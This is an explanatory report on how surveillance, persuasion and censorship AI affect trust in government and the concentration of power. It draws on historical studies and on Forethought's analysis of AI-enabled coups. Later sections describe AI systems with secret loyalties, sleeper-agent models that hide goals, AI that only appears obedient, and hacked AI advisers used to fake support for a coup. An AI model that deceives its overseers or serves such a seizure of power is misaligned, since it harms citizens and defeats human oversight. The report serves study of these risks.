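# AI tools for political control, trust in government and the concentration of power

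## What political control and trust mean, and which AI tools bear on them

Political control is any means by which rulers keep people from organising against them, whether by force, by surveillance or by shaping what they know. Older tools include police files, informers and press censors. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data and uses them to make predictions or to produce text and images, can now do some of the same work, and both dictatorships and elected governments buy it. People worry that these uses may erode trust in institutions and destabilise politics, and that they may help a few people take power and keep it.

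### Trust, stability and power

*Understanding the Drivers of Trust in Government Institutions in Korea*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, defines trust as a person's belief that another person or an institution will behave as well as they expect. Trust in government is therefore a belief held by citizens, and researchers measure it mainly through surveys. Whether a government deserves that trust is a separate question, which the OECD assesses by looking at aspects of the government's conduct such as reliability, integrity and openness.

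People may trust a government more or less than it deserves. A state that secretly taps its citizens' phones, for example, may enjoy trust it has not earned. If a newspaper exposes the tapping and trust falls, citizens have become better informed. So a fall in trust is not by itself evidence of harm, and high trust in surveys is poor evidence of good government, especially where people are afraid to answer honestly.

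Political instability means irregular or violent challenges to those in power, such as coups, mass unrest and disputed transfers of office, but not ordinary election defeats. Stability is not good in itself, since a police state can be very stable.

Democratic backsliding occurs when people already in office gradually weaken elections, courts, media and other checks. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg that scores the world's political systems, uses the term interchangeably with "autocratization". However, its wave of autocratization also includes autocracies that have become harsher.

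Concentration of power is a shift of decisive political power to fewer people, who face weaker constraints from others. It can go a long way while a country still holds elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the United States in 2025, V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third to its lowest point in over 100 years, while the scores for elections held steady.

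### A ruler's two problems

When a few people govern many, they have to manage both the population and each other. The political scientist Milan Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, calls these the problems of authoritarian control and authoritarian power-sharing. The problem of control is the threat from people excluded from power. Rulers respond with repression or with co-optation, which means giving people subsidies, salaries or seats in a compliant parliament in return for support. The problem of power-sharing arises between a dictator and the generals, party figures and officials he needs to govern. Either side can turn on the other, and no independent court can enforce their agreements.

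Nicolae Ceaușescu faced both problems in one week. In December 1989, Romania's government called a rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd turned against him. He ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

Dictators usually fall to regime insiders rather than popular uprisings. Svolik identified 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and established how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign interventions removed 16. Svolik assigns each fall to one category, although a popular revolt and soldiers' refusal to obey orders can be part of the same event,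 as they were in Romania. Even allowing for this overlap, insiders are a greater danger to a ruler than the public.

Repression makes that danger worse. Troops strong enough to put down a revolt are strong enough to seize the government, and once a regime cannot survive without them, they can demand money, autonomy and a say in policy. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power by ousting his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped for this reason. In their review of research on power-sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write that a ruler's promise to share power is worth little unless he would suffer for breaking it, and that allies who can punish him by force can also overthrow him.

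Software could change this balance if it does work that used to need people. Cameras and algorithms that replace informers would make it cheaper to watch a population. They might also let a ruler manage with fewer soldiers and officials, or watch the ones he still needs more closely, although he would then depend on whoever runs the software. The extreme case would be an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many human supporters. Elected leaders face milder versions of the same two problems. They also need officials who carry out orders and party colleagues who stay loyal, but they have courts to settle disputes and usually remain free after losing office.

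### Three families of tools

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or scores people from images, communications or records. For example, a face-matching program turns each photograph of a face into a long list of numbers. Engineers train it on many pictures of the same people until it produces similar lists for pictures of one person and different lists for pictures of different people. To identify a passer-by, the program compares their list with stored ones and reports a match if one is close enough. The operator sets the threshold for a match. A looser threshold produces more false positives (harmless people flagged as threats) but fewer false negatives (threats the system misses).

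Record linkage joins the files that different offices or companies hold on the same person. It matches them by a shared identifier such as a phone number or, failing that, by similar names, addresses and birth dates. A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do a particular thing. A statistical model fitted to past cases calculates the score from the person's records, and an official chooses how high it must be to prompt a home visit.

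Age checks on social media bring some of these tools into everyday life. A company may ask a user to photograph an identity card and then their own face, to check that they match. *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026), a yearly survey of online rights by the American advocacy group Freedom House, describes a Turkish bill that would require these checks to go only through the government's digital identity portal. That would tie every social media account to a real name, in a country where the authorities routinely arrest people for what they post. Parliament passed the bill in April 2026, but it still lacked full approval at the end of May.

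Chatbots and automated accounts are the AI tools used for persuasion. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. The model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of writing, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The chatbot's operator can add standing instructions that users never see, for instance to favour one policy or avoid one subject. Shops already do this to make customer-service chatbots try to talk people out of cancelling subscriptions. Automated accounts are programs that post under invented names. Simple ones repeat a few fixed messages, which makes them easy to spot, but an LLM lets each account write differently and reply to what people say.

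Information control covers automated moderation and models that refuse to answer or give slanted answers. Moderation software usually relies on a classifier, a program trained on examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. It scores each new post, and the platform deletes, hides or demotes posts that score too high. Email spam filters work the same way, and the same method can censor news of a protest if the program is trained to flag mentions of it instead of advertisements. Developers have more places to intervene with a chatbot. They can remove documents from the training text, train the model to decline certain questions, or put a filter between the model and the user. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. A slanted answer is harder to notice, because it can leave out an event as serious as a massacre without any change in tone.

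Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, divide the field differently, into mass surveillance, predictive policing and the manipulation of information. The last category combines propaganda and censorship, which makes sense for describing regimes but less for testing effects, because an experiment can measure whether a message changed somebody's mind, but censorship works by stopping messages from arriving. They traced six systems from conception to daily use, including number-plate readers in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain and a police data platform in China. Much the same features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected sharp differences. Three features recurred in varying combinations: administrative data turned over to law enforcement, gaps in regulation, and human reviewers whose supervision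 was mostly nominal.

Sania and colleagues argue that AI extends the reach of authoritarian practices, lowers their cost and makes it harder to say who is responsible for them, but they do not claim that AI creates these practices. They take the point about cost from earlier literature. Their study covers six systems, chosen partly because enough public documents about them existed, so it cannot establish how much cheaper surveillance has become or how common such systems are.

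### The two claims and the loop between them

The claim about trust is that surveillance, AI-generated persuasion and censorship lead people to expect worse of their institutions, which makes politics more volatile. The claim about power is that the same tools shift decisive power to the few who control them. Evidence that surveillance reduces unrest would count against the first claim but in favour of the second, because a government whose tools work well may face no protests and look stable while power gathers at the top.

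In one proposed loop, mistrust leads to unrest, unrest prompts governments to buy tools of control, and the tools create more mistrust. There is some evidence for each link. The OECD treats trust as essential to governing without force, which suggests that a government may turn to force once trust is gone. In Iran, protests over the economy spread across the country in January 2026. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities killed thousands of people and cut off almost all internet access for 20 days. By May, after a second and longer shutdown during the war with the United States and Israel, telecommunications companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who consented to surveillance.

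Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026, bears on whether these tools in turn cause mistrust. The London-based campaign group collects cases of facial recognition, phone extraction, spyware and similar methods in democracies and autocracies, and argues that they spread fear of reprisal and so corrode democratic institutions. The cases are evidence that the tools are used, but the claim that they corrode institutions is the group's own interpretation, and it rests on fear, which is different from mistrust.

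The loop can also break at any link. Mistrustful people may withdraw from politics. A government facing unrest may give people money instead of spying on them. Svolik recounts that before protests reached Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad's regime froze electricity prices and raised public salaries, and that the mass arrests and live fire came afterwards. Unrest can also bring down a government, as it did in Bangladesh, where an uprising drove out prime minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. Vesteinsson records the country's first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. The interim government still banned her party from the next election, and more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges. But if the loop had held, control would have increased after the unrest, and by Freedom House's measure Bangladesh instead made the largest gain of any country in the survey, for the second year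 running.

### The state of democracy and internet freedom

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) draws on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts, who rate separate features of each political system. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and has two components. One covers elections and the freedoms of speech, media and association that make them meaningful. The other covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to check the executive.

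On this basis, Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in autocracies. They find 44 countries autocratizing and 18 democratizing. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The size of the decline in the index depends on how countries are weighted. Weighted by population, the index has fallen 30% from its 2003 peak and is back at its 1978 level. With all countries weighted equally, it has fallen 10% from its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level.

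Freedom House scores 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 100 on political rights and civil liberties, using 25 indicators. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports losses in 54 countries and gains in 35. The share of people living in countries rated Free has fallen from 46% to 21% in two decades. The number of Free countries barely changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88, so most of that fall must come from populous countries leaving the group. Freedom House lowered the United States' score by three points to 81 but still rates it Free, while V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy.

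*Freedom on the Net* is more closely related to AI. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* sets out 21 questions, with up to 25 points for internet access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for violations of users' rights. Countries scoring 70 or more are rated Free, and those scoring below 40 are rated Not Free. For June 2025 to May 2026, Vesteinsson finds declines in 16 of 38 countries and gains in 8, and internet freedom fell for the 16th year in a row. For the previous year, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *Freedom on the Net 2025*, found 28 declines and 17 gains among 72 countries. The two years' counts are not comparable because Freedom House has since paused its coverage of 34 countries.

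The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the survey "more polemic than dispassionate analysis" in *Freedom Is Not Free License* (2020) and wanted it to focus on true violations such as political persecution. The complaint has some basis, since up to nine points depend on things like connection speed and price. A bigger limitation for this report is that the survey covers AI only within broader questions. Whether a state acquires technology to automate censorship, for example, is one of five prompts under a single question worth six points. Iran had the year's steepest decline, mainly because of killings, arrests and a shutdown of about 88 days, none of which requires AI.

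### What each kind of evidence can show

Indices like these can show democracy weakening in the same years that governments bought AI, but not that one caused the other. Evidence of causation has to come from more detailed research. Historians can use secret police archives and records of earlier media to follow effects over decades, but the technology was different. Theoretical models work out what would happen if rulers and citizens behaved in a stated way, but don't test whether they do. Statistical studies compare places or periods with more and less surveillance. Governments tend to put cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple correlation is misleading, and a study's reliability depends on how it deals with this problem.

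Documented cases show that something happened and often how, but rarely how common it is. Asking several chatbots the same political questions shows what they refuse to answer or distort, but not what readers believe afterwards. Persuasion experiments can show whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views, because participants are assigned to it at random, but those participants have agreed to pay attention and most voters have not. Election records describe real campaigns but don't show how the same election would have gone without AI. Surveys and experiments on trust record what people say about their government, and some people will give a safe answer where the wrong one is dangerous.

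## Historical evidence from secret police, broadcasting and the mobile internet

Researchers cannot randomly assign secret police to half a country, so they look for places where exposure to a tool of control varied for reasons that had little to do with people's politics, such as a hill that blocked a radio signal. They then compare what people with more and less exposure later did or said.

### Informers in East Germany

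The best evidence on surveillance comes from the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state that governed East Germany from 1949 to 1990. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, listed about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, together roughly one in 75 East Germans. Informers kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. People could lose a promotion or a place at university because of a bad report, and their relatives often got into trouble as well.

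Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, asked whether people who had lived among more informers trusted others less after reunification. The Stasi, like governments that install cameras, may have concentrated on places where it expected trouble, so the economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Each Stasi district office chose its own strategy, but the districts could not make laws, so these counties might differ in their number of informers and little else. To remove any remaining local reasons for recruitment, the economists predicted each county's share of informers from the average in the rest of its district and used only the predicted share.

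Stasi informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, with a range of 0.12% to 1.03% across counties. The standard deviation, a measure of how far counties typically lay from the average, was 0.14 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of informers lowered trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect is small, but it was still present in surveys from 2003 and 2008, long after the Stasi had gone. The same increase lowered the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, reduced monthly income by 84 euros, and increased the time people spent out of work in the two decades after reunification.

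Lichter and colleagues found no similar differences between the paired counties in data from the 1920s and 1930s, which suggests that the differences did not predate the Stasi. Turnout was already lower in the 1990 elections, before people could read their own files, so the damage seems to have come from the surveillance itself rather than from learning about it later.

The result depends heavily on the method. Across all the counties in the survey, people from places with more informers were slightly *more* trusting. The relationship turned clearly negative only once the economists compared neighbouring counties and adjusted for differences in population, industry and history. They suggest that the Stasi may have sent more informers to places with a stronger civic life, which is plausible. But district borders made only a modest difference to the number of informers. Informers' share of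 the population differed by an average of 0.15 percentage points between neighbouring counties across a border, and by 0.12 points between neighbouring counties in the same district.

The evidence on trust in government is also less direct than it sounds. The journal version, published under the same title (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021), reports lower trust both in institutions and between people. The 2019 version measures institutional trust by whether people intended to vote, followed politics or took part in it, but people may lose interest in politics without thinking any worse of the government.

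### Radio and television

Unlike secret police, who mainly collect information, broadcasters send it out, and their effect on a government depends on who controls the transmitter. Germany is an unusually clear example because control of the radio changed hands while the country was still holding elections. From 1929 the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, broadcast political news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations, five weeks before the last election in which other parties could compete at all.

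Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in each locality from the position and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote grew in places with and without reception. They calculate that radio hurt the Nazis at first, and that without it the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. By March 1933 the effect had reversed, and without radio the Nazis would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain between November 1932 and March 1933.

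The Nazis also fought that campaign by arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings, so radio was a modest part of it. Radio also did not make Hitler chancellor. His party had no access to the airwaves when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him, after negotiations among politicians who hoped to constrain him. Control of the state gave Hitler control of radio, which then helped him stay in power.

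Later Nazi propaganda worked best on people who were already disposed to believe it. Adena and colleagues measured old hostility to Jews partly by whether a town had carried out a pogrom during the Black Death, in 1348–50. In areas with more of that hostility, radio increased the number of anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and the number of Jews deported before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans. In areas with a sizeable Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, it reduced both. If listeners had only learned from the broadcasts that they could attack Jews without punishment, radio would not have reduced either number, so at least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other.

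Independent television can reduce the vote for a ruling party. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without the signal, controlling for how each voted in 1995. NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. These effects are large, perhaps because the government's party was only a few months old and voters knew little about it. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel.

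During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu extremists and their followers murdered at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that the new government would not punish the killers. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tested whether radio led people to kill. He compared predicted RTLM reception in 1,065 villages with the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. Reception differed between nearby villages because hills blocked the signal to some of them.

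A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with 12–13% more participants in the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, a tenth of the total, to the station. Another station, which did not broadcast calls to genocide, had no such effect. He also found that militia violence rose in villages whose neighbours had reception. This indirect effect accounted for about 16,000 militia members, compared with 6,000 for direct reception. One explanation is that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

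Critics object that people in villages with good reception did not necessarily listen. Yanagizawa-Drott had no listening figures, and only about a third of households owned a radio. But patchy listening would normally weaken a link between reception and violence, not create one, so the objection casts more doubt on his account of how radio worked than on his finding that it affected the violence. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, concluded that RTLM directly set off only a limited number of attacks, and otherwise helped coordinate local elites and reinforce what people were hearing in their villages. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of participation.

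### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Smartphones weakened broadcasters' control over information, since anyone could look things up and pass them on. Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to let people browse the web freely and watch videos on their phones. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) matched the spread of these networks to Gallup interviews with 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017.

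Regions within the same country got 3G at different times, so the economists could check whether attitudes changed when coverage arrived. They also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows network construction, to predict where coverage would grow more slowly. Both methods gave similar results. Over the decade, coverage reached another 39% of people in the average region, which lowered the share with confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), a summary of this research, compares the effect on government approval to that of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment.

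3G lowered approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet. Approval fell further where the government controlled newspapers and television, presumably because people there had no other independent news. The fall also depended on there being some wrongdoing to discover. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval, and FREE Policy Briefs put this group at about 10% of countries. Elsewhere, real corruption scandals did more in regions with 3G than in regions without it to convince people that their government was corrupt. Confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without mobile internet, did not change.

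So governments had probably not deserved a good part of the trust they lost. How large a part is unclear, because Guriev and colleagues had no data to test the role of false stories. Their findings on elections also fit badly with the idea that voters were simply becoming better informed. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G reduced incumbent parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points, but among opposition parties only populists gained. Voters who had merely learned that their government was corrupt could have turned to non-populist opposition parties too.

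Censorship appears to have protected governments from a loss of confidence, which counts against the claim that tools of control erode trust. But fear among respondents could also explain this finding. Gallup carried out about 80% of the interviews face to face, and people who were afraid to answer honestly would have expressed confidence whether or not 3G had changed their minds.

### When soldiers and officials would not act

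Surveillance and propaganda reduce the need for force, but a government may still need force when they fail. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. The regime had plenty of information from Stasi informers inside the opposition groups, and it had brought in thousands of police, soldiers and members of factory militias. Some of the militiamen failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, could not get a clear decision from Berlin and let the march go ahead, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

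Historians disagree about how much of this was refusal. Nobody has found a written order to fire on the crowd that evening, although the leadership had demanded an end to the protests. Egon Krenz, who became party leader nine days later, claimed credit for the peaceful outcome, but he called Leipzig back only after the marchers had passed the most dangerous point. Other accounts stress that the size of the crowd made it impractical to disperse, or that Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

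There is a similar dispute over why the Moscow coup of August 1991 failed. A group of Soviet ministers and security chiefs detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building with a large crowd of supporters outside. The plotters prepared an assault for the night of 20 August, but it never came, and the coup collapsed the next day. Officers of Alpha, an elite unit of the Soviet security service (the KGB), later said they had refused to storm the building, an account that suited them once the coup had failed. The plotters denied giving a final order, and some historians blame the plotters' hesitation for the failure. Both explanations could be true, because leaders who doubt their soldiers will obey have good reason not to give the order.

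If only a few people refuse orders, their refusal may change nothing. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him and cleared the streets anyway, killing at least hundreds of people.

### Mass armies, industrial labour and the vote

Over a longer period, people whose cooperation a state needs may be able to bargain for permanent rights. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European states came to depend on millions of conscripts and factory workers, who could mutiny or strike. On this argument, elites extended the right to vote because they could no longer do without these people. In Belgium, a general strike in 1893 pushed parliament into giving every adult man a vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra ones. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 and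 many women over 30 in 1918, during the First World War.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why elites would give the poor the vote instead of just money. An elite that fears revolution can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then defend their share at elections.

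Many cases fit this explanation poorly. Prussia had conscription from 1814 and a huge industrial workforce by 1900, yet until 1918 it weighted votes in its state elections by how much tax each man paid. The Soviet Union depended on a mass army and industrial labour for decades without allowing competitive elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without needing them as soldiers. For Britain, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue instead in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that much of the elite itself wanted a larger electorate, because politicians would then have to compete by offering public services such as sanitation rather than favours to a few.

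Rulers' need for ordinary people may have helped those people win the vote, but it was neither enough nor always necessary. It is also unclear what happens when that need goes away. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and France phased out conscription around 2000, and neither country took away anyone's vote as a result. This is only limited reassurance about the claim that AI removes rulers' need for cooperation, because both countries still depended on their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

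### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is the cost of watching each person. The Stasi tapped two million telephone conversations, according to Lichter and colleagues, and someone had to listen to a call to learn what was in it. Software can now transcribe calls and search them for names or topics, so a state can monitor many more people without hiring staff in proportion. It still has to pay for the equipment and for people to follow up what the software finds.

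The social damage done by the Stasi may not carry over so easily to AI surveillance. Stasi informers were people's friends and colleagues, and much of the mistrust they left behind may come from that betrayal. Lichter and colleagues measured the effect of the whole system, so they cannot separate the effect of surveillance itself from the effect of being informed on by a friend. Cameras might discourage protest just as well while doing less harm to trust between neighbours. The effect on protest is closer to what studies of facial recognition and unrest in China try to measure.

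Two-way conversation is new. A radio station sends the same programme to everyone, and Nazi radio lost support among listeners who disliked its message. A chatbot can find out what a person believes and change its approach, which might avoid some of that backlash. But listeners to a broadcast also know what their neighbours are hearing. RTLM's listeners learned that the government would let them kill, and that others knew it too. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't show people what others have heard, so chatbot propaganda may be worse at getting people to act together, even if it is better at changing individual minds.

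A ruler who uses AI would still depend partly on human staff. AI can take over much of the work of listeners, clerks and propagandists, but the outcomes in Leipzig and Moscow depended on armed men and the officials who commanded them. Even with better surveillance, someone would still have had to stop the marchers. The people who run the software could also refuse orders, though a ruler would have far fewer of them to win over or replace.

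## The theory that AI could let a few people take or keep power

If AI reduced the number of people a ruler had to win over, the freedom he gained would depend on how much the need for supporters constrains rulers now.

### Why the number of supporters matters

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, links a ruler's behaviour to the number of people he has to keep happy. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, such as all adult citizens or all members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy it includes a large share of the voters, but in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the theory, even a leader who is supposed to serve everyone stays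 in office by satisfying the coalition, and the coalition's size affects the balance he strikes between private rewards and public goods.

Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in office. He could divide it among the supporters he needs, or build clinics and roads worth $3,000 to every citizen. If he needs 500,000 supporters, dividing the money gives each only $2,000, so they prefer the clinics and roads, which also benefit everyone else. If he needs 1,000 supporters, each can have $1 million, and he has no reason to build anything for the public.

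Members of a small coalition also have more to lose by switching sides, because they are less likely to get a place in the rival's coalition. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of one million, and a rival would choose the same number at random, a supporter who helps the rival into office has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen. With a coalition of 500,000, the chance is one in two. So a ruler with a small coalition has fewer people to please and can treat them worse before they desert him.

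These predictions are hard to test separately from the effects of democracy, because democracies have large coalitions almost by definition. The theory also treats supporters as interchangeable, even though generals are not. Svolik's count of fallen dictators suggests that the few people a dictator depends on are also the most likely to remove him. AI could matter most by doing the work of generals and security chiefs, because a ruler could then shrink his coalition without leaving anyone in it strong enough to overthrow him.

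### What the argument assumes about AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out a detailed version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They considered systems that would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and hacking, and would control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. No such systems existed when they wrote in April 2025, and robots still can't fully replace soldiers. They acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when AI would surpass human experts, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years, and judged it probable enough to be worth studying.

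Their argument relies on the number of AI workers as well as their skill. They calculate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a single AI developer could run 1 billion to 10 billion human-level copies. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so they could do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. For physical work, they cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, though they accept that robots first need to get much better.

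The argument does not require a single dominant AI company, although one would make a coup easier. It also applies whether or not developers solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If they solve it, they can align a system with one person, and if they fail without realising it, somebody may still attempt a coup with AI that only appears obedient.

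### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

A leader has to win over soldiers and officials, who have consciences and careers of their own, but an AI workforce could simply obey him. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, because the public would press strongly for government AI to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could argue that military AI should obey him as soldiers do. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a government facing a rival power rushes to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has decided which takes priority, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

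The law may be unclear even in an established democracy. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson says that an army of robots answering only to the president would violate the spirit of the United States Constitution. But the framers never considered robots, and he is not confident that the text rules them out. A president could also point out that military drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it.

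A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, deliberately built into an AI system that would behave normally in most situations. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the likeliest culprits, because they control how the systems are made. If companies use AI to build later AI, one compromised system could pass the loyalty on to its successors, some of which might be used in government or the military. Researchers have already trained experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to detect, and thought that putting a secret loyalty into a major system unnoticed would be very difficult. The worry is that later systems may be better at hiding a loyalty than outside auditors are at finding it.

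A few people could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI for themselves. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought expects fewer companies to lead the field in future, because by one estimate the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and because governments might merge companies' projects for security reasons. Fewer people within a company could have access too. Its researchers need powerful models to do their jobs, but if AI replaces the researchers, only senior managers may still have access.

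Anthropic provided a partial example of restricted access in spring 2026, when it held back its Claude Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could protect their systems first. A private company therefore decided which organisations could use a powerful tool and when, although its purpose was defensive and this was very different from one executive keeping a model to himself.

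Each of these advantages makes the others easier to get. An executive whose AI staff obey him without question could have them build secret loyalties into later systems. Outsiders are less likely to notice if nobody else has AI as capable.

### Routes to power

A coup can succeed with a small part of the army. Davidson draws his account of how this works from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a coup as a problem of expectations. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the army backs them, and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true. On AXRP, Davidson suggests that a tenth of the forces could be enough, even if most of the rest privately support the government, because they don't know that their colleagues support it too.

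If armies adopted autonomous weapons, a plotter could get that tenth without persuading any soldiers. He might command the weapons officially, they might be secretly designed to obey him, or he might hack them. The rest of the army, human or automated, would only have to do nothing. AI could also help with a traditional coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup already has broad support.

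A second route is to build a private army instead of using the existing one. Today that takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice. Forethought imagines a company whose AI designs new weapons in months and whose factories run without human workers who might talk. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the factories to make a fleet of small armed drones. This route demands the most from the technology, because it requires rapid invention and a large robot industry. It also requires a government that lets one firm grow to that size before acting.

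In the remaining route, the person seeking more power already holds office. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences while leaving his allies alone. He could replace officials who might refuse or leak, including those who run elections, and use the best AI for campaign messages and legal strategy. Venezuela's leaders turned a long-standing democracy into an authoritarian state without AI, by gradually taking over its institutions. Davidson thinks AI makes this route considerably more plausible. It also looks like the most realistic of the three, because the president needs no secret loyalties and can claim at each step that he is using the lawful powers of his office.

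Winning an international race for AI would not protect a country from these dangers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) questions whether a state that won such a race could remain stable at home, because whoever controlled its most powerful system might bypass every political and military authority in a "snap coup".

### A worked example of refusal

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose an illegal order can be carried out only if 20 people all comply, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 3 people, the chance rises to about 73%.

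Now suppose that copies of one AI model take all 20 places, and that this model also has a 0.1 probability of refusing. If the copies all refuse or comply together, the order succeeds 90% of the time, as it would with one person. With 17 copies and 3 people, there are in effect four independent decisions, and the chance of success is about 66%. The leader's chances improve because the order depends on fewer independent decisions, even though no individual has become more obedient.

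The simple calculation exaggerates the protection that a large staff provides, because real people don't decide independently. An officer who sees others obeying is more likely to obey, and one who hears of a mutiny may join it. Because decisions tend to match in this way, all 20 people are more likely to comply. In the extreme case where everyone copies the first person, 20 officers offer no more protection than one. Leaders also choose their staff. If a ruler picks people who each have only a 2% chance of refusing, all 20 comply about 67% of the time. And many orders can be carried out despite a few refusals, as when the Chinese army replaced General Xu and went ahead. At the original refusal rate, an order that needs only 18 of the 20 people has about a 68% chance of success, up from 12% when it needs all of them.

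It may also be wrong about AI. Copies of a model can behave differently if they have different instructions or information. More importantly, the probability of refusal depends on how developers train the model, and they could make it much higher than 0.1. A model that refused nine times in ten would stop most of these orders on its own, and bribes or threats against family wouldn't work on it. But a leader might be able to reword the order and try again, and with three independent attempts he would succeed about 27% of the time. Repeated attempts are much riskier with people, since an officer who refuses to join a plot may report it.

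### Governments that no longer need their citizens

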